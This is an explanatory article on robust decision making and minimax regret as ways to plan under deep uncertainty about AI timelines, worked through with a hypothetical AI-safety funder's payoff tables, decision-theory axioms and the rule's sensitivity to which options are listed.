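# Robust decision making and minimax regret in AI strategy

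## Planning when forecasts of AI disagree

Decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) is a family of planning methods for people who must act before they know, or can agree on, what the future holds. Planners have used it mainly for water supply, flood protection and other areas where today's choices have effects for decades. The best-known of these methods is robust decision making (RDM), developed at the American research organisation RAND, in which analysts test strategies in many simulated futures and revise the ones that fail. Minimax regret is a simpler rule from decision theory. For each strategy, it considers how far the result could fall short of the best available choice in each possible future, and it picks the strategy whose largest shortfall is smallest. People who plan for advanced artificial intelligence have taken an interest in both methods because forecasts of when it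 will arrive differ by decades.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compared the forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) current early that year. They define AGI as systems able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds that a similar milestone would arrive by 2047. In a survey one year earlier, the date was 2060. On Metaculus, which pools many forecasters' predictions, the median in early 2026 was about 2033. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years.

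Part of the gap comes from definitions. Metaculus uses a less demanding definition of AGI than many researchers do, and when the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour instead, the median answer moved to 2116. But Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. These people hold different views of how progress works. One camp expects that using more computing power and data with current designs will produce AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Another thinks that researchers still lack important ideas, and expects AGI between the 2030s and the 2050s or later. A third mainly doubts that capable systems will change the economy quickly, whenever they arrive.

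Experts also disagree on narrower questions. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a short list of famous mathematics problems) by 2040 at 81 per cent, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent. A planner could not tell from the survey which group to believe.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

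In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put reliable probabilities on what may happen, from uncertainty, where they cannot. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference with car crashes and economic growth. People can calculate the likelihood of a crash from ample records, but they have no such record for the long-term growth of the world economy, so a probability for it would be unreliable and impossible to check.

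The term "deep uncertainty" came later. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, took the phrase from a talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow on climate policy and gave it their own definition. By that definition, deep uncertainty exists when at least one of three things is unknown to the parties to a decision or disputed among them: the right model of the system, the probabilities of its inputs, or how to value the outcomes.

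Unlike Knight's definition, this one includes disagreement. A committee faces deep uncertainty if its members' forecasts conflict, even if every member is confident in a precise forecast. AI fits the definition well. People disagree about the model when they dispute whether present designs can reach AGI, and about probabilities when they predict different dates for it. They also disagree about values. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may weigh security against innovation differently.

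### Predict, then act

Most formal planning follows a sequence that Lempert and colleagues call "predict-then-act". The planner lists the options, predicts the outcome of each, and puts a value on every outcome. If several futures are possible, the planner also gives each one a probability. To find an option's expected value, the planner multiplies its value in each future by that future's probability and adds up the results. The planner then picks the option with the highest expected value.

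The sequence has worked well in engineering, finance and business. Lempert and colleagues grant that, where its assumptions hold, it is the only logically consistent way to decide. They object to using it for long-range problems with many parties, where nobody has a solid basis for the probabilities.

When forecasts of AI disagree, planning can stall before anyone has compared the options. Kalra and colleagues warn that the usual process, which requires the parties to agree on assumptions first, invites gridlock when they hold different beliefs. Lempert and colleagues add another reason for deadlock: parties to a policy dispute know which assumptions favour which policy, and tend to choose probabilities that support what they already want. It is easy to suspect this in the AI debate, since the firms that invest most in AI are often the ones that announce the shortest timelines. Their forecasts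 may still be right, but a sceptical regulator has little reason to adopt them.

Even if the parties agree, they may settle on a plan that suits one forecast and performs badly if that forecast fails. Kalra and colleagues give two examples of how easily forecasts fail. In the 1970s, analysts used a century of data on the American economy to project the country's energy use in 2000. Nearly all the projections were far too high, because the analysts could not foresee the 1973 oil shock and the gains in efficiency that followed. The second example shows that a stated margin of error gives little protection if it is too narrow. Each year the US Federal Reserve asks economists for a range that should contain the next year's change in GDP nine times out of ten. From 1993 to 2010, the true figure fell outside the range in six of the 18 years, when about two misses would have been expected.

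Forecasters of AGI have less evidence to work from than either group. Economists can check their forecasts each year, but AGI is a single event with no earlier instances on which to score forecasters. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts. More discussion may not resolve such disagreements either. In a tournament on existential risk, skilled general forecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the dangers of AI after months of structured debate.

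A defender of expected value can fairly reply that a planner who must act will act on some view of the odds, even if nobody writes it down, so it is better to state that view and reason from it. This is hard to fault when one person is spending their own money, and Lempert and colleagues accept that a single decision maker might come to trust a particular set of probabilities. Their argument is strongest when several people with different expectations and interests share the decision, as on a foundation's board or in a government, because the others need not accept one member's honest probabilities.

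### The alternative from RAND

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* grew out of about a decade of work at RAND on how to use computer models when any single prediction is likely to be wrong. Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed asking which actions today would serve long-term interests across many possible futures, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. They thought advances in computing made this practical. Many standard tools of decision analysis date from the 1950s, when computers were weak and analysts had to reduce their knowledge to a few best estimates. By 2003 a computer could run hundreds or even millions of cases, and people could search the results for strategies that did reasonably well in most of them. The three had already applied the approach to problems in defence, government and business. Their book was its first full application to long-term policy, with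 global sustainable development as the test case. They offered it as a demonstration of the method and made no policy recommendations from it.

Kalra and colleagues describe the change as one of order, in which analysts first examine the options under many different assumptions and the parties then look for agreement on what to do. RAND's researchers have since applied the idea to AI. Sarma and colleagues argue that the useful policy question is how to prepare for a range of AI futures, and they compare this with military planning, where staffs prepare for a serious contingency without first agreeing on how likely it is.

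### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a funder has a fixed sum to spend on AI safety but does not know when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The funder considers three scenarios, called Short, Medium and Long after the time until transformative AI arrives. A scenario is a described future used to test a plan, with or without a probability attached.

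The funder chooses from a menu of four strategies. Sprint pays for urgent work on today's AI systems. Build trains people and founds institutions, which take years to become useful. Split does some of each. Reserve pays for general preparedness, such as emergency planning, that helps about equally whenever AI arrives. The payoff table gives each strategy's result in each scenario in points, where more is better.

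| Strategy | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint (urgent work) | 90 | 30 | 10 |
| Build (people and institutions) | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Split (some of each) | 40 | 55 | 55 |
| Reserve (general preparedness) | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Each row shows how one strategy fares across the different futures. Build earns 100 points in the Long scenario but only 10 in the Short one, where AI arrives before the new institutions are ready. Each column compares the strategies within one future. In the Short scenario, Sprint is best by a wide margin. Split's payoffs are not the averages of the two rows above it, because half of a programme may not deliver half of its benefit.

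The figures are made up, but the trade-off is real. According to Sarma and colleagues, if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, developers may release dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If it arrives much later, they note, the money spent on hurried preparation will have been unavailable for other needs.

A table like this already depends on a good deal of judgement. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, observes that starting from one assumes the decision maker has thought of every action worth considering, found every contingency that matters, and divided up the possible futures so that the result of each action is clear. Decision theorists also usually want the scenarios to be independent of the actions, which is reasonable for a funder too small to change when AI arrives but less so for a large government.

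To calculate expected values, the funder needs weights for the three scenarios. With equal weights of one third, Sprint's expected value is (90 + 30 + 10) ÷ 3 = 43.3. The same calculation gives 56.7 for Build, 50 for Split and 45 for Reserve, so Build has the highest expected value.

Equal weights are also a forecast, since they put the chance of Short at one in three. Suppose the funder consults three advisers instead. The first expects AI soon and gives Short, Medium and Long weights of 60, 20 and 20 per cent. Sprint is then worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 62 points. The second adviser thinks Medium is most likely, and the third thinks Long is.

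| Weights for Short, Medium, Long (per cent) | Sprint | Build | Split | Reserve | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 43.3 | 56.7 | 50 | 45 | Build |
| First adviser: 60, 20, 20 | 62 | 38 | 46 | 45 | Sprint |
| Second adviser: 30, 60, 10 | 46 | 49 | 50.5 | 45 | Split |
| Third adviser: 10, 30, 60 | 24 | 79 | 53.5 | 45 | Build |

The advisers agree about every number in the payoff table but still recommend three different strategies. A moderate change in the weights can also change the result. If Medium and Long share the remaining weight equally, Sprint overtakes Build once the weight on Short passes about 43 per cent, less than ten percentage points above the equal-weights figure. Reserve doesn't come first under any weights, even though it is the only strategy whose result is certain.

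The funder could average the advisers' weights. Build then scores highest again, with 55.3 points to Split's 50, Reserve's 45 and Sprint's 44. But the first adviser ranks Build last and will want to know why all three opinions should count equally. Agreeing on how much to trust each adviser is no easier than agreeing on when AI will arrive.

The funder still has to spend the money, so it needs a way to choose even if its advisers and board cannot agree on any set of weights.

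## Minimax regret and how it differs from planning for the worst case

Decision theorists have two well-known rules for choosing without probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald studied the first, maximin, in a 1950 book. Leonard Savage reviewed the book a year later, objected that maximin was too pessimistic, and suggested what became known as minimax regret. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give this history and add that decision theory does not rank maximin, minimax regret, or expected value as the most intelligent way to choose.

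To use maximin, a planner finds the worst payoff of each strategy and picks the strategy whose worst payoff is highest. If w(c, s) stands for the payoff of strategy c in scenario s, the planner looks for

max over c of [ min over s of w(c, s) ]

In the funder's table, the worst payoff is 10 for Sprint (in the Long scenario), 10 for Build (in the Short scenario), 40 for Split and 45 for Reserve. A planner using maximin picks Reserve because its worst payoff is the highest. When a table shows costs instead of payoffs, the same rule is called minimax cost, and the planner picks the strategy whose highest cost is lowest.

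Maximin is an extreme form of caution. Anderson and Zachary (2022) show in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that a planner who did use probabilities would make the same choices as under maximin if their aversion to risk grew without limit. The worst scenario would then outweigh all the others, however unlikely it was.

### Measuring the shortfall

Regret is the gap, in one scenario, between a strategy's payoff and that of the best strategy on the menu:

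regret of c in s = [ max over d of w(d, s) ] − w(c, s)

Here d runs through every strategy on the menu, including c. Minimax regret picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest:

min over c of [ max over s of regret of c in s ]

The best payoffs in the funder's three scenarios are 90, 60 and 100. Subtracting each strategy's payoffs from these gives the regrets.

| Strategy | Regret in Short | Regret in Medium | Regret in Long | Largest regret |
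|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 0 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Build | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Split | 50 | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Reserve | 45 | 15 | 55 | 55 |

Minimax regret picks Split, which leaves the funder at most 50 points short of the best possible result in any of the three scenarios. Reserve comes close, but in the Long scenario it earns 45 points and Build earns 100, a gap of 55. Maximin does not count that missed gain. Expected value with equal weights picked Build, so the three rules pick three different strategies from the same table.

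*Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) describes maximum regret as shorthand for the most a choice can fall short of the best available one. Minimax regret therefore doesn't require anyone to feel regret.

### Why planners prefer regret to raw payoffs

Suppose the funder adds a fourth scenario, in which AI does great harm almost whatever anyone does. Sprint earns 3 points there, Build 1, and Split and Reserve 2 each. Maximin now picks Sprint, because its worst payoff is 3 and no other strategy's is above 2. The funder therefore gives up large gains in other scenarios for one extra point in a scenario where nothing helps much. Minimax regret still picks Split, because no strategy has a regret above 2 in the new scenario. Anderson and Zachary see this as a main attraction of minimax regret, since it gives weight to scenarios in which the choice makes a real difference.

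Regret also leaves out anything that all the strategies have in common. Anderson and Zachary's example is a British planner who must decide how much electricity generation to build without knowing whether homes will switch to hydrogen heating. If they do, the country will have to pay for hydrogen infrastructure. That bill is hard to estimate and doesn't depend on which power stations are built, yet it could determine the result under minimax cost. Regret compares strategies only within a scenario, so the bill cancels out.

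Manski gives a practical reason from medicine. When a planner must choose between treatments using data from a randomised trial, maximin ignores the data. Savage had seen this problem and called the rule "ultrapessimistic". In common trial designs with balanced groups, minimax regret comes close to the obvious rule of choosing the treatment with the better average result. But Manski reports a case, found by the economist Jörg Stoye, in which minimax regret ignores the trial data too. This happens when patients differ in some continuous trait, such as age, and the planner assumes nothing about how the effect of treatment varies with it.

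Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems. Each problem had three possible decisions and two equally likely scenarios, and they drew all six costs independently from between 0 and 1. Minimax cost gave an expected cost of 12/35, or 0.3429. They could not easily find an exact figure for minimax regret, but simulation gave 0.3286, about 4 per cent lower. A planner who knew that the scenarios were equally likely and minimised expected cost would average 0.325. Minimax regret therefore closed about four fifths of the gap between minimax cost and this planner without using the probabilities.

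This comparison is modest support because real costs are seldom independent random numbers, and it scores both rules by expected cost with known, equal probabilities, which a planner facing deep uncertainty doesn't have. It does show that a rule can avoid using probabilities without raising the average cost much, and that maximin raises it more than minimax regret does.

Public bodies have a further reason to use minimax regret: their decisions can have serious financial consequences for individual firms, so they value a fixed procedure that leaves little room for suspicions of favouritism. Planners often call the rule "least worst regret", and researchers have proposed it for siting facilities, managing waste and building flood defences.

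### The case for the rule

The argument for minimax regret assumes that the planner has no probabilities worth defending. A planner who does have them gains nothing from using regret, because the strategy with the lowest expected regret always has the highest expected value. Regret compares a strategy's payoff with the best possible payoff in each scenario, and that best payoff is the same whatever the planner chooses, so the ranking of strategies by expected value doesn't change.

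It is also agreed that nobody should choose a dominated strategy, one that does no better than some alternative in any scenario and worse in at least one. This rule eliminates none of the funder's four strategies, since none dominates another. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) concludes that in such cases a planner can call the choice reasonable but not optimal.

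Supporters of both maximin and minimax regret want a strategy that does tolerably well in every scenario, but they define "well" differently. Under maximin it means a high payoff, and under minimax regret it means a payoff close to the best achievable in that scenario. Manski prefers the second definition because maximum regret measures how much damage the planner's ignorance can do. If maximum regret is small, the strategy is nearly the best one whichever scenario turns out to be true.

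This last premise is the easiest to dispute. Suppose any result below 45 points would be a disaster for the funder. Reserve is then the only safe choice, and the 55 points the funder may forgo in the Long scenario hardly matter. Someone who uses minimax regret has to build such thresholds into the payoffs, because the rule uses only the differences between payoffs.

Other supporters start from axioms, general conditions that a decision rule should meet, and work out which rules meet them. The mathematician John Milnor began this work on minimax regret in 1951. Three of the axioms he considered show how the rules differ.

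| Change to the payoff table | Expected value with equal weights | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same amount to every payoff in one scenario | Same choice | Choice may change | Same choice |
| List the same scenario twice | Choice may change | Same choice | Same choice |
| Add a strategy that the rule does not pick | Same choice | Same choice | Choice may change |

Each rule fails one of the three. If the funder lists Short twice, perhaps because two technical routes lead to it, equal weights give Short half of the total weight. Sprint then has the highest expected value, with 55 points, and Build falls to 45. Listing Short twice doesn't affect minimax regret, but minimax regret does depend on which strategies the funder is comparing.

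In 2011, Stoye gave a set of eight axioms that only minimax regret satisfies. One is symmetry, which in effect forbids the planner to treat any scenario as likelier than another. According to *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), this axiom distinguishes plain minimax regret from a broader rule that applies regret to a set of probability distributions. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that maximin satisfies symmetry too. Both rules also show a form of ambiguity aversion, roughly a preference for hedging.

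Two of Stoye's axioms require that, when a new strategy is added, the planner either keeps the old choice or switches to the new strategy. The first applies when every strategy's result is certain, as Reserve's is. The second applies when the new strategy does not beat the best existing strategy for any scenario. Minimax regret satisfies the second axiom because such a strategy does not change the best payoff in any scenario, so the regrets of the existing strategies stay the same.

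How much the axioms prove depends on whether the planner accepts them. A funder with no view on timing may accept symmetry. Someone who is sure Long is less likely than Medium, but cannot say by how much, has good reason to reject it.

### Savage's theorem and the case for expected utility

In 1954 Savage published a theorem that critics have used against minimax regret ever since. He proved that people whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions act as if they had given every scenario a probability and every outcome a utility, a number for how much they value it, and then chosen the option with the highest expected utility. Anderson and Zachary conclude from this and later theorems that a rule that implies no probabilities will, in some circumstances, break a condition one might expect a rational decision to meet.

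Minimax regret violates several axioms of rational choice. One is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a strategy the planner does not choose should not change the choice among the others. If Build and Split were the only options, the funder's largest regret would be 30 with Build and 45 with Split, so the rule would pick Build. When the other strategies are added, the rule picks Split.

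Another is transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers y to x and z to y also prefer z to x. Anderson and Zachary construct a case in which a planner who compares three options two at a time prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z.

The rule also breaks Savage's sure-thing principle, under which, if two strategies do equally well in some scenario, their payoff there should not affect the choice between them. Suppose two strategies both have a regret of 90 in one scenario and smaller regrets everywhere else. Minimax regret ranks them equally, even if one is much better in all the other scenarios.

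Anderson and Zachary prove that, when there are three or more options, a rule for combining regrets can avoid the trouble with irrelevant alternatives only if it amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Their proof covers rules that vary smoothly and never count extra regret as an improvement.

The proof changes the cost of a third option. If that cost falls low enough in one scenario to set a new benchmark there, the regrets of the other two options rise by the same amount in that scenario. Independence requires that this not change the preference between those two, so the preference can depend only on the difference between their regrets. A smooth rule with this property has to trade regret in one scenario against regret in another at fixed rates, which are probabilities once the planner scales them to add up to one.

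Minimax regret does not always resemble expected value with equal weights, though supporters sometimes say it should because it treats all scenarios alike. Anderson and Zachary give a small counterexample. The numbers are costs, so lower is better, and they are also the regrets because the lowest cost in every scenario is zero.

| Option | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
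| x | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| y | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| z | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A planner using minimax regret picks x, but a planner minimizing expected cost would not pick x under any set of probabilities. Let pB and pC be the probabilities of B and C. The expected costs are 4 − pB − pC for x, 5pB + 2pC for y, and 5 − 5pB − 5pC for z. So x is at least as good as z only if pB + pC is at most 1/4, and at least as good as y only if 6pB + 3pC is at least 4. These conditions cannot both hold, because 6pB + 3pC is at most 1.5 when pB + pC is at most 1/4.

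Tossing a coin to choose between y and z has an average cost of 2.5 in scenario A, 2.5 in B and 1 in C. Option x costs more than that in every scenario, so anyone who judges options by their average cost should reject x, however likely they think each scenario is.

If the planner allows the coin toss as an option, minimax regret picks it, and the conflict with expected cost disappears. A planner who thought A and B equally likely, and C impossible, would expect y and z each to cost 2.5 on average and would be willing to toss the coin. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) gives the general result. If the problem is treated as a game against nature in which the planner may randomise, a minimax regret choice in equilibrium is also the best choice under a particular set of probabilities, which statisticians call the least favourable prior. The counterexample therefore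 depends on a short list of all-or-nothing options, and should be less of a concern for a funder that can divide its budget freely.

In the funder's problem, Split has the highest expected value under some weights, including the second adviser's, but only when the weight on Long is below about 22 per cent. The third adviser, who puts Long at 60 per cent, could fairly complain that the funder is acting as if it had rejected her forecast. Reserve, the maximin choice, is harder to defend, because a coin toss between Sprint and Build would average at least as many points in every scenario.

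### What defenders reply

Manski argues that the critics judge decision rules by the wrong standard. The funder wants a good result from the choice in front of it. Savage's conditions concern consistency across many hypothetical choices, and Manski sees no value in that consistency for its own sake. In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff called the failure of independence a very serious objection, but Manski notes that Chernoff gave no argument beyond his own sense of what is reasonable. The economist Amartya Sen later argued that such conditions cannot settle the matter apart from the context of the decision. Manski instead considers whether breaking the conditions leads to worse results. He points out that when minimax regret picks a single strategy, no other available strategy dominates it.

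That assurance covers only the listed strategies. In the three-by-three example, neither y nor z dominates x, but the coin toss does, on average. A planner who relies on Manski's defence should therefore check whether the strategies can be mixed before choosing one.

Defenders have a stronger argument when they point out how little guidance Savage's theorem gives a planner. *Coping with Inductive Risk* stresses that the probabilities in the theorem are mathematical constructs implied by a pattern of hypothetical choices, and need not match anything in the world. The theorem gives no guidance on which probabilities to adopt, so the funder's three advisers could all satisfy Savage's conditions and still disagree, with one recommending Sprint, another Split and the third Build. Savage's original proof also requires infinitely many scenarios, and many later versions assume that people can rank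 lotteries between actions. Anderson and Zachary think that some of these assumptions are less likely to hold in infrastructure planning.

Lim and Park raise a problem that is harder to dismiss as hypothetical. A planner may use minimax regret to decide in advance how to respond to evidence, then want to do something else when it arrives. They compare this to a regulator that publishes its rule for approving drugs and later rejects a drug that meets every condition. This conflict can arise because the least favourable prior depends on the problem and the available options, and may be very different from what the planner believes after seeing the data. It does not arise for someone who starts with probabilities and updates them in the standard way. An AI funder that expects to learn a lot about timelines in the next few years should take this problem seriously.

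The most recent defence makes the rule depend more on judgements about the scenarios. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, let a planner give each scenario a number from 0 to 1 for how fully it belongs on the list. These numbers need not add up to 1. The planner multiplies each regret by its scenario's number before finding the largest. If the funder gives Short 0.5 and the other two scenarios 1, Build's largest regret falls from 80 to 40. Split's is then 45, so Build replaces Split as the minimax regret choice.

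Dominitz and Manski propose three properties that any rule of this kind should have. It should respect dominance, it should ignore scenarios with a membership of zero, and if it picks a strategy that is best in some scenario, it should still pick such a strategy when that scenario is given more weight. Weighted minimax regret always has all three. Weighted maximin can fail the second, because multiplying the funder's payoffs in the Long scenario by zero would give every strategy a worst result of zero and leave all four tied. Measuring outcomes as losses fixes this, but weighted maximin can then still fail the third.

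The weights changed the funder's choice from Split to Build, so the decision can depend on how they are set. This is a drawback because advisers who disagree about the probability of Short are likely to disagree about its membership too, for the same reasons. Dominitz and Manski have not yet tested whether people find memberships useful in practice, but they plan to study how decision makers would set them.

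## How the list of options changes the minimax regret choice

Another weakness of minimax regret, which weighting the scenarios does not fix, is that the choice can depend on which other strategies are on the list. Regret measures how far each strategy falls short of the best one available in each scenario, so adding a strategy can raise the regrets of all the others. The choice may then switch from one of the original strategies to another, even though the added strategy is not chosen.

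This dependence on the list of options violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Theorists also state that condition in terms of preferences: if a planner prefers one strategy to another, changing a third strategy's payoffs should not reverse that preference. Expected value and maximin satisfy both forms of the condition because they score each strategy using only its own row of the payoff table.

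### A fifth strategy

Suppose the funder receives a fifth proposal, Emergency, for a crash programme that helps only if transformative AI arrives soon. It scores 110 points in the Short scenario and 0 in the other two. The best payoff in Short rises from 90 to 110, so every other strategy's regret in that scenario rises by 20.

| Strategy | Regret in Short | Regret in Medium | Regret in Long | Largest regret | Largest regret before Emergency |
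|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 20 | 30 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Build | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Split | 70 | 5 | 45 | 70 | 50 |
| Reserve | 65 | 15 | 55 | 65 | 55 |
| Emergency | 0 | 60 | 100 | 100 | – |

The minimax regret choice changes from Split to Reserve. Emergency and Build tie for the largest regret of any option, so a funder using this rule would not pick Emergency.

Adding Emergency doesn't change the payoffs of Split and Reserve, so Reserve still earns 5 points more than Split in Short and 10 points less in both Medium and Long. Before Emergency was added, the rule compared Split's regret in Short (50) with Reserve's regret in Long (55). Now both strategies have their largest regret in Short, where Reserve's is 5 points lower, and Reserve's disadvantage in Medium and Long no longer affects the comparison.

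Any newcomer that earns more than 95 points in Short and nothing elsewhere displaces Split, not just one that earns 110. If the newcomer earns v points in Short, with v above 90, Split's largest regret is v − 40 and Reserve's is the larger of v − 45 and 55. The two are equal when v is 95. Above that, Reserve is the minimax regret choice until v reaches 135, and then Sprint is. The newcomer itself is the choice only if v is above 190.

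Removing a strategy can have the same effect. If Sprint is removed from the original menu, the largest regrets become 35 for Build, 45 for Split and 55 for Reserve, so the rule picks Build. If Build is removed instead, Sprint and Reserve tie for the lowest at 45, and Split has 50. The choice of Split from the original menu therefore depends on the presence of both Sprint and Build, which the funder has rejected.

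A small change to a rejected option can change which option minimax regret selects. Kvekvetsia (2016) shows this in *Methods for Planning Under Uncertainty* with a made-up example from electricity planning. A planner chooses between a small, a medium and a large investment, whose largest regrets are 58, 8 and 7, and so picks the large one. Then the running cost of the small investment falls from 14 to 11 per unit. Its largest regret is still 40, far above the others, but it is now the cheapest option if demand is low. This raises the large investment's regret in that scenario from 7 to 10, so the planner switches to the medium one. The large investment has the lowest expected cost before and after the change.

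### Choosing the winner with a decoy

A decoy is an option that nobody will choose but that changes the choice among the others. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding a suitable decoy can make any strategy the minimax regret choice if it is strictly the best in at least one scenario.

The decoy is designed to do extremely well in the scenario where the favoured strategy is already best, and very badly in every other scenario. It gives all the old strategies large regrets in that first scenario, but the favoured strategy's regret is the smallest because its result is closest to the decoy's. If the decoy does well enough there, these regrets exceed the favoured strategy's regrets in every other scenario, so the favoured strategy has the smallest maximum regret of the old strategies. The rule doesn't pick the decoy because its results in the other scenarios are so bad.

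With the right decoy, any of the funder's four strategies can win.

| Decoy's payoffs in Short, Medium, Long | Sprint | Build | Split | Reserve | Decoy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoy | 90 | 80 | 50 | 55 | – | Split |
| 110, 0, 0 | 90 | 100 | 70 | 65 | 100 | Reserve |
| 140, 0, 0 | 90 | 130 | 100 | 95 | 100 | Sprint |
| 0, 0, 140 | 130 | 80 | 85 | 95 | 90 | Build |

The numbers under the strategies are their largest regrets. Reserve wins in the second row although it isn't the best strategy in any scenario, so the theorem doesn't cover every case in which a decoy works. Two decoys can make the rule choose any strategy that no rival matches or beats in every scenario. Together, they raise the benchmark so that it is the same amount above the favoured strategy in every scenario, say 200 points. That strategy's largest regret is then 200, and each rival's is larger because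 the rival does worse in at least one scenario. Each decoy must also do badly enough in some scenario that the rule rejects it.

### Why a better formula doesn't help

Anderson and Zachary prove that a smooth regret rule that satisfies independence reduces to expected cost. This leaves little room for a planner to keep regret but combine the numbers in some safer way than taking the largest. The least obvious step in the proof is the one from independence to fixed rates of exchange between regrets. It is easiest to see on a graph with two scenarios, where each strategy is a point whose coordinates are its two regrets, and curves join the points that the planner considers equally good.

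A new benchmark shifts all the other points equally, so under independence the indifference curves must have the same shape everywhere. They must also be straight. Suppose the planner is indifferent between two points but prefers the halfway point to the first. Going from the halfway point to the second point is the same move from a different starting place, so the planner must also prefer the second point to the halfway one. The planner would then prefer the second point to the first, which contradicts the indifference. The curves are therefore parallel straight lines, and their slope is the fixed rate of exchange. Under minimax regret the curves have right-angled corners, and adding Emergency moved Reserve from one side of a corner to the other.

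*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* describes a parallel result, in which a set of standard axioms leads to expected utility if the axioms must hold for every menu. A planner who insists on independence from the menu therefore has to adopt probabilities or give up regret. The planner could replace regret with maximin, but regret was attractive in the first place because maximin is extremely cautious.

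### Preferences that run in a circle

If planners compare strategies two at a time, menu dependence can leave them without any ranking. The payoffs below produce a cycle.

| Option | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| y | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| z | 1 | 3 | 0 |

When only x and y are compared, the largest regret is 3 for x and 2 for y, so the rule picks y. It also picks z over y, and x over z. If a committee uses the rule to compare two options and then compares the winner with the third, it will always choose the third, so whoever sets the order decides the result. If the committee compares all three at once, the options tie.

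Comparing the funder's original four strategies in pairs produces no cycle, but Build wins every one of its pairwise comparisons while Split wins when all four are compared together. In pairs, Split beats only Reserve. It loses to Sprint as well as Build, with a largest regret of 50 against Sprint's 45.

### When applicants supply the options

Funders often choose a set of projects, and the list of options then contains every possible combination. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects whose results add up, so no project makes another more or less useful. The table gives each project's net benefit.

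| Project | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Y | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | −3 | 2 |

If only X and Y apply, the minimax regret choice is to fund both, with a largest regret of 1. If Z also applies, the choice is to fund only Y, so X loses its grant even though Z gets no money. This happens because Y and Z together would earn 4 points in scenario C, where the best result without Z was 2. X and Y together earn 1 point there, so their regret rises from 1 to 3. Funding only Y has a largest regret of 2.

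The choice can also depend on whether the funder considers proposals separately. In another of Anderson and Zachary's examples, two identical projects each cost 3 in scenario A if they go ahead, and 4 in scenario B if they don't. If the funder considers each project alone, minimax regret favors funding it, because the largest regret is 3 with the project and 4 without it. If the funder considers them together, the minimax regret choice is to fund just one, with a largest regret of 4, compared with 6 for funding both and 8 for funding neither. This result is easier to defend, since funding one project is a hedge between the two scenarios. It also isn't caused by the regret calculation, because minimax cost gives the same result.

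Project Z might be an honest application, but a dishonest one would change the funder's choice in the same way. Suppose the organisation behind Sprint also submits a crash programme, with a projected 140 points in Short and none elsewhere. The funder turns down the crash programme and pays for Sprint, which it would otherwise have rejected. Nobody finds out whether the 140 points were realistic, because nobody carries out the programme.

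To plan this, the applicant needs a rough idea of the funder's payoff table, and the funder has to believe the projection. A public body that publishes its rule and scenarios makes the table easier to estimate, even though a main reason for using minimax regret is to look impartial. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Energy system planning using minimax regret*, warn planners that they cannot avoid the failure of independence and need to watch for gaming. They derive this warning from the mathematics and report no case of a firm trying to game the rule.

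### Living with menu dependence

One defence is that the choice's dependence on the menu is not a fault, because regret is about missed opportunities and a new opportunity ought to matter. If the funder could have earned 110 points in Short, then Split leaves it 70 points below the best possible result, and it would be odd to keep reporting a regret of 50. This fits Manski's view that maximum regret measures how far a choice can fall below the best available one. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) goes further and uses failures of independence to identify ambiguity, meaning that a person does not rely on a single set of probabilities.

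The defence works best when the new option is real. It gives the funder a reason to exclude a fabricated proposal, but an honest proposal that nobody wants still changes the choice. The decision also depends on which options the planner thinks of. Two funders with the same money and beliefs would choose differently if only one of them had thought of Emergency. A planner who lacks probabilities doesn't have to accept this, since maximin doesn't need them either and its ranking of two options doesn't depend on which other options are on the list.

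Accepting menu dependence also means giving up a single ranking of the options. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player who minimises regret and is indifferent between three actions. When one of the three becomes unavailable, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other. No single preference order can represent these choices, so the theory has to specify a choice for each menu separately. A foundation that ranks its applicants by largest regret therefore cannot rely on the same ranking after one withdraws. Sprint comes last of the funder's original four, but if it withdraws, Build moves from third place to first.

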